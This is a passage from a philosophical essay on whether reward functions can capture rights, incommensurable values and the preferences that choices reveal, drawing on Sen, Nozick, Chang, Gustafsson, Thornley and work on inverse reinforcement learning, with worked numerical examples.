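But suppose Nadia tosses a coin before every session. Her expected count is 5, well within the limits, yet on half the days the same party goes first twice. On average, she puts each party first as often as if she had tossed the coin once, at the start, to choose between her two acceptable policies. Both procedures meet the same thresholds on expected totals, because those totals depend only on how often, on average, she takes each action in each state.

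### Who reads the book

Rights restrict what other people may do, and many also give the holder control over something. Nozick held that respecting rights is different from minimising violations of them. A reward function can reflect this difference by penalising the agent's own violations, as it did for Vera's constraint against killing. This penalty doesn't settle what counts as a violation, which often depends on the holder's choices.

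*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) tries to build people's control over private matters into a ranking of outcomes for society. On Sen's account, if a person has a right to decide a private matter, then for some pair of outcomes that differ only in that matter, whichever one the person prefers must rank higher for society. Sen combined this with the Pareto principle, under which one outcome must rank higher than another if everyone prefers it.

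In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. In Econlib's version, Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| Comparison | Reason | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it, or Prude does | Prude decides what Prude reads | Nobody reads it |
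| Lewd reads it, or nobody does | Lewd decides what Lewd reads | Lewd reads it |
| Prude reads it, or Lewd does | Both men prefer the first | Prude reads it |

If u is the number that a ranking assigns to each outcome, these comparisons require u(nobody) > u(Prude) > u(Lewd) > u(nobody). No number is greater than itself, so no numerical ranking can satisfy all three comparisons. Treating each set of available outcomes as a separate state, as with the 80 per cent rule, does not help, because when all three outcomes are available, each ranks below one of the others, which leaves none that the reward function could permit.

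The cycle depends on both the rights and the Pareto principle. Without the principle, we could assign 2 to Lewd reading the book, 1 to nobody reading it and 0 to Prude reading it. But Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that rights can produce a cycle by themselves. Suppose two people each have the right to choose between a white and a blue shirt. The first wants their shirts to match and the second wants them to differ. In each of the four combinations, one of them would rather change shirts, and four such changes lead back to the first combination. If each person's preference about their own shirt always determines the ranking, every combination ranks below another.

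Each person can still have a reward function despite both cycles. Prude's could assign 2, 1 and 0 to the outcomes, from his most preferred to his least, and Lewd's could do the same for his own ranking. The paradox is a problem for someone who wants a single reward function that measures how good each outcome is for society and also respects everyone's rights.

### Rights as limits on strategies

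Nozick replied to Sen that rights do not rank outcomes. People settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and a social ranking can apply only to what remains open. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) developed a formal alternative to Sen's account along these lines, in which a right concerns which strategies people may use, and the outcome is whatever results when they use them.

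Their main example against Sen also involves white and blue shirts. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) explain it in detail in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*. Two people choose shirts at the same time, without knowing each other's preferences. Each ranks the four combinations as follows, with the first person's shirt listed first.

| Rank | First person | Second person |
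|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, white | White, blue |
| 2 | Blue, blue | Blue, white |
| 3 | White, blue | White, white |
| 4 | Blue, white | Blue, blue |

Suppose both are cautious and choose the shirt whose worst result is least bad. At worst, white gives each of them their third choice and blue gives them their fourth, so both wear white. The second person would have preferred the outcome where the first wears white and the second wears blue, which differs only in the colour of their own shirt. If that person is decisive over this pair, as Sen's account allows, society has chosen an outcome it should have rejected. Yet nobody interfered with anyone's choice of shirt. If both had instead been optimistic and aimed for their first choice, the first would have worn white and the second blue, with the same preferences and rights.

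This account suits reward functions better than Sen's does. We can give each person a reward of −1 for interfering with the other's choice of shirt and leave the outcomes unranked. Rights that restrict people's motives are harder to express. Pattanaik and Xu discuss an employer whose worker may be either a Hindu or a Muslim. The worker's right to choose a religion still lets the employer fire him, but not for his religion. They suggest representing this right by permitting two strategies, firing the worker whatever his religion and keeping him whatever his religion. The right forbids the strategy of firing him if he is a Hindu and keeping him if he is a Muslim, and it also forbids the reverse.

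A reward function can't express a worker's right not to be fired for his religion, for the same reason it can't express the rule that a judge must treat all defendants alike. If both permitted strategies are optimal, so are the two forbidden ones. We could avoid this by counting "firing him for his religion" and "firing him for laziness" as different actions and penalizing only the first. Pattanaik and Xu observe that this builds the motive into the description of the action. An observer who sees the worker leave with his belongings would then not know which action the employer had taken.

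Threats cause a related difficulty. Pattanaik and Xu imagine a society whose laws have just given women the right to go out unescorted, and a husband who will punish his wife if she does. She values staying at home at 100 and going out and being punished at 10. If she values going out unpunished at only 40, she would stay at home anyway, and Pattanaik and Xu doubt that her husband has violated her right. If she values it at 120, she stays at home only because of his threat, and they think he has violated her right.

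In both cases she stays at home and he does nothing. A reward function that gives him −1 for punishing her makes punishment suboptimal in the state where she has gone out. But she never goes out, so his total is 0 in both cases, and it would also be 0 if he had never intended to punish her. Abel and colleagues formalize this limitation. Their test compares totals from the starting state, so it cannot distinguish two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

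### Giving up a right

People can waive many of their rights, so whether an act violates a right may depend on consent. Borrowing Ana's car, for example, is wrong unless she has given permission. A reward function can reflect this if the state records whether she has given permission and whether she has withdrawn it, much as the robot records the patient's consent.

Waivers also suggest a way out of Sen's paradox. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, describe Gibbard's proposal that people may bargain their rights away. Prude and Lewd both prefer Prude's reading the book to Lewd's reading it, so they could agree that Prude will read it and Lewd will not. This works only if the rights are alienable, meaning that their holders can give them up. If Prude keeps his right to decide what he reads, he can put the book down once Lewd is bound by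 the agreement, and he would want to, because his first choice is that nobody reads it.

McQuillin and Sugden use an example adapted from the economist Friedrich Hayek to show that this difference is easy to miss. A mine owner is the only employer in town and wants her workers to attend a particular church. In one version, an employment contract can require a worker to attend, and he can then stop only if she agrees. In another, he remains free to attend or not, whatever he has signed.

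A common way to represent rights is to list the outcomes that each person or group can guarantee. The worker alone can guarantee that he stays unemployed, with or without church. The owner alone can guarantee that she doesn't hire him. Together they can bring about any combination of work and church. This list is the same in both versions, but only the second version protects the worker if he changes his mind after signing.

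A reward function for the owner can express the difference if the state records the contract. In the first version, she gets 0 for holding the worker to the church clause, and in the second she gets −1. But an observer won't learn which function is right unless they see a worker try to leave the church.

### What someone could have done

A right can protect an option that its holder never uses. Suppose a tenant has a right to be able to leave her house, and her landlord locks the front door every night to keep out burglars. This does no wrong if she can leave by a back door. If there is no back door, locking the front door violates her right by trapping her inside, even if she sleeps until morning.

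Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal because they depend on what is possible as well as what happens. A modal reward function takes as input the state, the action and the probabilities of actions leading from one state to another. It can therefore give the landlord −1 for locking the door if that leaves the tenant no way out, and 0 if she has another exit.

Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward function can match such a task in any one environment but can't match it in all environments, except in trivial cases. The landlord's two houses illustrate this. If both houses have the same states and actions, an ordinary reward function must assign the same reward to locking the front door in each. A penalty large enough to protect the tenant in one house would therefore rule out a harmless precaution in the other.

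Enlarging the state can fix the reward function here too. If each state recorded whether the tenant can get out, a penalty whenever she can't would work in both houses. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible environment, including those in which the record is wrong. The enlarged reward function works only where the record is right, so someone has to check the exits of each new house. Ana can keep track of her promises by remembering what she said, but the landlord can't tell from remembering what his tenant did whether she could have left, because she might have stayed in every night either way.

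The employer's case is even harder. He fires his only worker, a Muslim. Whether this violates the worker's right depends on whether the employer would have fired a Hindu. No record of the past contains the answer, and neither does a complete description of what was possible, since he could have fired or kept a worker of either religion. The missing fact is the employer's policy. To include it in the state, we would have to know his policy already, but the reward function was supposed to determine which policies are permissible.

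## Can a reward function express values that cannot be ranked against each other?

During the Second World War, one of Jean-Paul Sartre's students had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying at home to look after his mother. He thought neither option was better. Suppose a reward function represents this by giving both options a reward of 10, and the Free French then offer him a slightly more useful posting, worth 10.1. According to the reward function, he should now leave, but he would probably be as undecided as before.

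According to the small-improvement argument, the two options in such cases were never equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version of the argument to 1958, when R. Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. If neither career is better, and a slight improvement to the legal career doesn't make it better than the musical one, then the two are not equally good either, which makes them incommensurable.

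Changing the numbers doesn't help. If leaving and staying have different scores, the one with the higher score counts as better. If their scores are equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other, which isn't true of incommensurable options. Such options therefore violate completeness, the axiom that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences must satisfy completeness and three other standard axioms before a Markov reward function can represent them.

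*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) uses the word "incommensurable" only for values that have no common unit to measure the gap between them. We may still be able to rank such values. Saving a life is better than eating a cake, although nobody can say by how many units. The student has the further problem that he can't rank his options.

### Several utility functions that must agree

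We can represent the student's ranking with more than one utility function. Suppose we score each option by how much it helps France and his mother, in that order. Leaving scores (8, 2), staying scores (2, 8), and the better posting scores (8.1, 2.1), perhaps because it also lets him send a little more money home. He thinks a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on France would be reasonable, with the rest on his mother.

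| Option | Scores for France and his mother | Total if France's weight is 0.4 | Total if France's weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 8, 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Leave for the better posting | 8.1, 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Stay | 2, 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

If one option counts as better than another only when both functions give it a higher total, the improved posting is better than the original one, but neither posting is better or worse than staying. A large enough improvement would still make leaving better than staying. If both scores for leaving rose by more than 1.2, leaving would have the higher total under either weight.

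Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed an early theory of preferences that leave some options unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences between lotteries, provided the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms and the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite set does. One lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility.

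The set is also essentially unique. Adding a function with a weight of 0.5 to the student's set would not change his rankings, because its totals are the averages of the other two. But widening the range of weights to 0.3 to 0.7 would leave more pairs of options unranked. So if we knew how he ranked enough options, we could work out the range of his weights.

A single function with a weight of 0.5 never reverses a ranking the student accepts, because when the other two functions rank two options the same way, so does their average. But it also adds rankings he rejects. For example, it gives 5.1 to the better posting and 5 to staying, so maximizing it means leaving.

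Uncertainty about the right weight leads to the same result. If an agent thinks weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely to be right, can't learn more, and maximises expected utility, it averages the two reward functions and leaves for the better posting. An agent can therefore be unsure what someone values and still treat every small improvement as decisive.

Requiring the functions to agree can also settle choices that look undecidable. In a puzzle from Caspar Hare, described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin toss determines the outcome of each of two acts. In a version with the student, the first act leads to the better posting on heads and to a slightly improved version of staying, scoring (2.1, 8.1), on tails. The second act leads to staying on heads and to the original posting on tails. However the coin lands, the first act's outcome is not better than the second's,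 because one involves leaving and the other staying. Yet both utility functions give the first act an expected utility of 5.1 and the second 5. Hare agrees that we should choose the first act.

Another approach replaces each number with an interval. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) gives conditions under which utility intervals can represent incomplete preferences. One option is better than another if its whole interval is higher. If staying had an interval from 7 to 13, it would overlap with leaving at 10 and with the better posting at 10.1. But a slightly better version of staying would need an interval entirely above 13, which would also put it above leaving. Intervals can therefore preserve the student's indecision when one option improves slightly, but not when the other does.

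### What an even split hides

Economists who use revealed preference, the view that choices show what people prefer, usually assume completeness. IRL also assumes completeness when it looks for a single reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of human choice in machine learning. In this model, λ sets the amount of noise in people's choices.

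If half of a large group of students in the same position leave, the model implies that the two options are equally good. If the noise is 1 and the posting improves by 0.1, the share who leave should rise to 1/(1 + e^−0.1), or 52.5 per cent. If the options are incommensurable and the students simply pick one, the share could stay at 50 per cent. We would need about 1,600 students for a shift of 2.5 percentage points to be two standard errors from zero. If the share stayed at 50 per cent, we could also explain that by assuming more noise, since with noise of 10 the model predicts only 50.25 per cent.

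A third comparison, between the better posting and the original one, would be more informative. Suppose 99 per cent of students choose the better posting when staying isn't available. Under the model, the improvement must then be large relative to the noise. If students also split evenly between the original posting and staying, 99 per cent should choose the better posting over staying. If they still split evenly between the better posting and staying, a single utility function with this kind of noise can't explain their choices.

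But that doesn't show that the options are incommensurable. Each student might have complete preferences, with half giving France a weight of 0.4 and half a weight of 0.6. They would all choose the better posting over the original one, and half would take either posting rather than stay. A single student whose weight for France changed from day to day would produce the same pattern over repeated choices. The choices would rule out a single fixed set of weights, but every choice could still reflect a definite preference.

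Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, explains why it is hard to distinguish indifference from what he calls a preferential gap, where someone has no preference between two options but is not indifferent between them either. If we relabelled every case of indifference as a gap in preferences that satisfy expected utility theory, the person's behaviour could stay the same. Gustafsson therefore treats insensitivity to some small changes in the options as the mark of a gap. To detect one, an observer would have to see how someone responds when the options get slightly better or worse, and most records of behaviour don't show this.

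### Weighted sums and trade-off lists

Wang (2025, revised 2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the usual ways of building agents with several objectives can't identify incommensurable options. The most common method adds the objectives together with fixed weights, which assumes completeness because any two options are then either ranked or tied. Skalse and Abate prove that only these weighted sums reduce to a single reward, but their theorem doesn't show that anyone's values have such weights.

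The other method keeps the objectives separate and lists the options on the Pareto front, which are those that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Wang discusses research on liver transplants in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers over longer distances gives sicker patients better access but increases transport time. The researchers identified the rules that did worse than another rule on some measure and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

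Two options can both be on the Pareto front even when the choice between them is easy. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the front, because only the second provides cake. Options on the front may also be equally good. A shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, although each bundle contains more of one fruit. The front therefore doesn't separate incommensurable options from those that people can easily rank or consider equal.

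The student's two weights can rank some options that the front leaves unranked. If the only options are leaving, at (8, 2), and one that does little for France and slightly more for his mother, at (2, 3), both are on the front. But leaving scores higher under both functions, by 4.4 to 2.6 when France's weight is 0.4 and by 5.6 to 2.4 when it is 0.6.

Wang suggests building agents this way, using several reward models with slightly different weights. The agent would prefer one option to another if every model scored it higher, and would recognise a hard choice if the models ranked the options differently. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare someone facing incommensurable options to a jury whose members rank them differently. Wang doesn't test the proposal, and such an agent would have trouble recognising when options are equally good. Two options can have the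 same total under both of the student's weights only if they have the same scores for France and for his mother. If he thought two ways of helping were exactly equally good despite having different scores, the agent would wrongly classify the choice as hard.

The designer also has to decide which weights are reasonable. Choices alone may not reveal this, because the same even split could come from students who disagree with each other or from students who each find the choice hard. Wang considers asking people directly whether two options are equal or incommensurable, but doubts that most could reliably tell the difference.

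Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against using utility functions to represent human values. They cite experiments as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. They conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. A system that treats the approximation as exact might steer people towards one career or form of society before they have formed a preference.

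Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for utility functions within a narrow task, where people are often willing to settle how much one objective counts against another. A utility function is a compact way to record the result. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then acts on a ranking that may still have gaps. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the evaluations can always be weighed against each other.

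### Is the student's ranking really incomplete?

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument shows. Raz thinks such options cannot be ranked at all. He imagines someone offering a married person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. People find such offers insulting, and Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion involves refusing to compare companionship with money. On his view, a reward function that puts a price on the month misrepresents the marriage, however high the price. Ruth Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

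Chang thinks that many of these options are comparable, but through a fourth relation called parity, distinct from better, worse and equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She argues that a small difference in one respect can't make two comparable people incomparable, so every earlier sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, must be comparable with Mozart too. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, she concludes that they are on a par. Critics question whether a series of small differences can carry comparability that far.

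John Broome instead explains such cases by vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether leaving is better than staying, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but his argument relies on a disputed principle, and Rabinowicz's *Incommensurability and Vagueness* offers a model that allows both.

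The simplest explanation is that the student doesn't know which option is better, or whether they are exactly equal. If so, the fact that he doesn't prefer the better posting to staying is no evidence against a single utility function. Wang replies that the choice would seem just as hard if the student could predict exactly how much he would help France and his mother. That makes ignorance of the consequences an unlikely explanation, but the student might still not know how much each consequence matters.

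The same two functions, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, can model all these views.

| View | What the two functions represent | Is there one correct reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Reasonable weightings that leave the options unranked | No |
| Parity | Reasonable weightings of options that are on a par | No |
| Vagueness | Ways of making a vague comparison precise | It is indeterminate which one is correct |
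| Ignorance | Candidates for the true weighting | Yes, but the student doesn't know it |

The argument also assumes that rankings are transitive. If the better posting is better than leaving, and leaving is as good as staying, then the better posting must be better than staying. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone could keep completeness and give up transitivity. The student would then regard both postings as equal to staying, even though one posting is better than the other. A reward function can't represent that either, because equality between numbers is transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) argue that cases like the student's may threaten rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete.

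### Does rationality require a complete ranking?

If incomplete preferences were irrational, a reward function that filled in the missing rankings might be correcting a mistake. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that they are irrational, by describing a series of trades that leaves someone with such preferences worse off.

Suppose Nina has a place at a law school and can't rank it against a place at a music college. She swaps law for music, then pays £100 to swap back. Neither swap leaves her with something she likes less than what she had just before it, but she ends up with her original place and £100 less.

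A reward function that gives 0 to permissible choices and −1 to impermissible ones can reproduce this problem. Suppose an option is permissible whenever no available alternative is better. The reward function then matches all of Nina's verdicts about single choices, including her indecision after a small improvement. But each of her swaps also gets 0, so making the whole series of swaps and losing £100 is an optimal policy.

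Nina could avoid the loss by stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of offers in which, given his principles, a rational person with incomplete preferences must lose, even though she knows the whole series in advance.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps the law place and pays £100 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She keeps the law place and pays £200 | She gets offer 3 |
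| 3 | She gets the music place | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She gets the music place and pays £100 | She keeps the law place for free |

Gustafsson argues that Nina should take a sure outcome instead of moving on to a choice that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. At offer 4 she can't rank her options, so she might accept and pay £100 for the music place. At offer 3 she should therefore accept the music place for free. Offer 2 is then a choice between paying £200 for the law place and getting the music place for free. She can't rank these, so she might pay the £200. At offer 1 she should therefore pay £100 to avoid that risk, even though she would have kept the law place for free by refusing every offer.

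Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, and that the argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false. Nina can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she refuses the free music place at offer 3, she won't pay £100 for it at offer 4. If she refuses to pay £100 for the law place at offer 1, she won't pay £200 for it at offer 2. She can then safely refuse offer 1, because she will end up with one of the places for free. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Petersen (2023) developed a general rule of this kind and showed that it protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

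Gustafsson objects that only the options still open should matter. By offer 4 the free music place is gone, and if Nina refuses to pay because it was once available, she treats a sunk cost as a reason. His assumption resembles the Markov requirement on rewards, since both ignore the past unless it affects the present state. He allows that earlier choices can change how good an option is now, as a promise might, but denies that merely turning down an option can. To follow Thornley's rule, a reward function would need states that record the options Nina has refused.

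Broome defends a similar kind of consistency. He thinks that when Nina chooses law over music, she also decides against any worse version of music. She may later change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier decision. Chang holds that when options are on a par, people can create new reasons by committing to one. If Nina commits to law and later turns down a slightly better place at the music college, an observer who sees only that refusal may infer that she always preferred law.

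## What does a choice fail to show about a person's values?

Economists have been trying to infer preferences from choices rigorously since 1938, when Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of the "last vestiges of utility analysis". Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces the project to a worry about measurement. Economists explained purchases by the utility buyers expected from them, but most thought nobody could measure utility. Samuelson proposed to start from choices instead and require only that they be consistent.

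### Choices that fit a ranking

Paul Samuelson's condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest form, the condition is that a person who picks x when she could have had y never picks y when she could have had x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to rule out longer cycles, and showed that a shopper who satisfies the stronger condition behaves as if she were maximising a utility function. Samuelson had been trying to get rid of utility, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a finite set of choices to construct a utility function that fits them.

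A related condition, which Amartya Sen called α, shows how consistency produces a utility function. Suppose a café customer picks exactly one drink from any menu. Condition α requires that if she picks tea from a menu, she also picks tea from every shorter menu that includes it. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) cites Sen's result that α guarantees a ranking when a person always picks exactly one option. In this ranking, the drink she picks from the full menu gets the highest score, the drink she picks when that one has run out gets the next highest, and so on. The top-scoring drink on any shorter menu is one she once picked from a list that included all the others, so by α she picks it again.

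Skalse and Abate relate inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to revealed preference because both infer preferences from behaviour. Economists choose a family of utility functions, estimate its parameters from observed choices, and use the result to predict choices from other sets of options. IRL does much the same for sequences of choices. Both predictions depend on assuming that something about how the person scores her options stays fixed when those options change.

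### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, quoted in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008), a dinner guest finds one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

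When one apple is left, she takes nothing, which requires u(nothing) > u(apple). When two are left, she takes one, which requires u(apple) > u(nothing). No fixed pair of scores can satisfy both. She also violates condition α, because she picks an apple from the longer menu but refuses the same apple when the menu shrinks to that apple or nothing. Bossert and Suzumura add that she violates the weak axiom and most of the other standard conditions. Her behaviour makes sense as table manners, since it is polite to leave the last apple for someone else.

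Allowing for random error does not help. Suppose she takes an apple at 10 per cent of dinners where one is left and at 90 per cent of dinners where two are left. An observer who sees equal numbers of both kinds of dinner fits a Boltzmann model with one score for any apple and one for nothing. The best fit predicts that she takes an apple 41 per cent of the time when one is left and 59 per cent when two are, and it puts the score for an apple slightly below the score for nothing. The observer would conclude that she mildly dislikes apples and chooses erratically, when she likes apples and fairly reliably follows a rule against taking the last one.

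### Redescribing the options

Suppose a guest declines the last apple at one dinner but takes an apple at another, where there are two. The usual explanation is that taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different options. If taking the last apple scores −1, taking nothing 0, and taking an apple while leaving another 1, she maximises her score at both dinners. A reward function can assign these scores whenever its states record how many apples are left.

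Baccelli and Mongin point out that after the redescription, neither menu contains the other, so condition α no longer restricts the two choices and holds only trivially.

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclical, but Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. If staying at home counts as a different option depending on what he turned down, the cycle disappears. Broome argued in 1991 that redescribing options like this could excuse almost any preferences.

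Mamou adds Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She likes Rome, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. The scores below fit their choices.

| Options | Both choose | Maurice's scores | Mauricette's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Home 3, Rome 2 | Home 1, Rome 0 |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Rome 2, mountaineering 1 | Rome 3, mountaineering 2 |
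| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Mountaineering 1, home 0 | Mountaineering 2, home 1 |

If all three options were available, we might expect Maurice to go to Rome, since staying at home would still be cowardly, and Mauricette to go mountaineering, since Rome would still make her homesick. We could therefore tell them apart by offering all three options, but only if we assume that their reasons carry over to the new choice.

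Without any such assumption, every option needs a separate score on every menu. Ten options then need 5,120 scores instead of 10, because they form 1,023 menus and each option appears on 512 of them. Suppose a person's random errors follow a known pattern, so that her choices reveal the gaps between the scores on each menu. If the scores are the same on every menu, her choices determine them up to a single constant, since adding the same number to all ten leaves the gaps unchanged. If each menu has its own scores, there is an unknown constant for each of the 1,023 menus, and we can learn nothing about one menu from her choices on another, as with the reward function copied from Vera's verdicts.

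Broome proposed two ways to limit redescription. One is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one of them. The other allows any distinction, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about the difference justifies a preference. Good manners presumably justify the guest's distinction, while Maurice's case is less clear. Either rule would restore some content to the consistency conditions. But to infer someone's principles, an observer would first have to decide which considerations are good reasons, and deciding that is a large part of what moral principles are for.

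Dreier instead asks whether the distinction matters to Maurice himself. Would he rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering? His scores of 3 and 1 imply that he would, but he could never actually face that choice, so we would have to learn his answer from something other than his conduct. Mamou objects that Mauricette might fail this test, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

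Bossert and Suzumura keep the norm separate from the apple's score. For each menu, they list the options that a norm forbids, such as taking the last apple, and require the person to choose the best of the rest. An apple can then score higher than taking nothing at both dinners. This describes the guest better than giving the last apple a low score, but it takes the norm as given. If we could invent norms freely, we could explain any choice by saying that a norm forbade everything else.

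### Acting from commitment

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes her feel ill acts from sympathy, and her own welfare is involved. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she is ready to act against it because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another they could have chosen.

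In 1973, Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to show how a choice can mislead an observer about a person's values. Suppose two prisoners each get 2 years if both stay silent and 10 if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20. Each cares only about his own sentence, but both follow a code against informing, so they stay silent.

An observer who knows that each man expected the other to stay silent might explain their silence by concern for each other. Let w be the weight that each puts on a year of the other's sentence. Staying silent then counts as 2 + 2w years and confessing as 20w, so silence is better if w is more than one ninth. With that much concern, either man would serve an extra year to spare the other ten. The code against informing gives him no reason to do that, so the observer could badly mispredict what he would do.

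Daniel Hausman disagrees with Sen about what "preference" should mean in economics. According to Beck, Hausman treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, which take in everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Duty then helps determine her preferences, and she can't knowingly choose against them. This usage is reasonable, and it suits reward functions, which have to include whatever motivates the person if they are to predict her behaviour. But it means we can't infer directly from what someone chooses what is good for her. It also means that an accurate reward function for a prisoner who stays silent may combine fear of prison, loyalty and habit. Only some of these look like moral principles, and we can't tell from his silence which of them produced it.

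### What the person thought she was choosing

Hausman's best-known argument against revealed preference theory is that choices reveal a person's preferences only if we also know the person's beliefs. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who infers that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about his next meal. The same problem affects moral inferences. If Ana goes to the concert because she thinks her friend is moving on Sunday, her choice is not evidence that she takes promises lightly.

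Beliefs also explain another of Sen's examples. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. As in the case of the apples, adding an option reverses her choice between the other two, tea and staying at home, which violates condition α. Here, though, the added option changes her mind by giving her information about the acquaintance.

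Suppose tea in a drug-free home is worth 2 to her, staying at home 0, tea with a cocaine user −2 and taking cocaine −5. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her acquaintance uses cocaine, accepting the invitation is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Once the acquaintance offers her cocaine, tea is worth −2, so she stays at home. Her scores for outcomes never change, so an observer who knew her beliefs could explain both choices with one set of scores. Knowing the polite guest's beliefs would not help an observer do this, because that guest knew exactly what the apple was.

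### Is preference anything more than choice?

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two claims that are often called revealed preference. The first, about evidence, is that economists should test their theories only against choices. The second, about what exists, is that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choices. Someone can accept the first and reject the second by treating choices as evidence of preferences, just as physicists treat tracks as evidence of the electrons that left them.

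Dietrich and List argue that if our best theories of decision-making need preferences and beliefs, we should provisionally accept that these are real, as we do with unobservable entities in physics. They give the example of a guest who always takes the second-largest apple. She may be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. All three explanations fit her choices, but they imply different thoughts and possibly different behaviour elsewhere. If she wants approval, for example, she might take the largest apple when nobody is watching.

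Beck also makes a causal argument against treating preferences as choices. Economists often explain a choice by citing a preference, but if the preference is just the choice, the explanation is that someone chose falafel because she chose falafel. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. She recommends the view that a theory explains by unifying what it covers, so a single pattern that accounts for many choices could explain them without causing them.

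*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts Hausman's point that economists need to know some of a person's beliefs to describe her options, but maintains that they can still treat preferences as patterns of choice. Beck reports Thoma's two conditions on describing options. The description must agree with what the person believes about them, and it must include any feature she perceives that would change her choice. If someone drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, the meeting belongs in the description. Economists then need no theory of how coffee, nerves and ambition interact in her mind. Thoma counts this as an advantage because the same theory can apply to people who make decisions in very different ways.

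Beck replies that the features that would change her choice are the ones her preferences respond to, so Thoma has brought motives back under another name. He also argues that we can treat preferences as real mental states without knowing how they work. If we saw this woman only on days without meetings, a function that always scored coffee above tea would fit every choice. It would summarize those choices correctly but misdescribe what produces them. Thoma's conditions do little about Broome's worry either. Maurice's choice depends on what else is available, so they would allow his redescription whether or not he has a good reason for it.

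### Which criticisms apply to inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the reward function as distinct from the behaviour it explains, so it does not have to equate preference with choice. Some of these criticisms therefore do not apply to it.

| Criticism | Does it apply to IRL? |
|---|---|
| A choice can't explain itself | No, because the reward function is distinct from the behaviour it explains |
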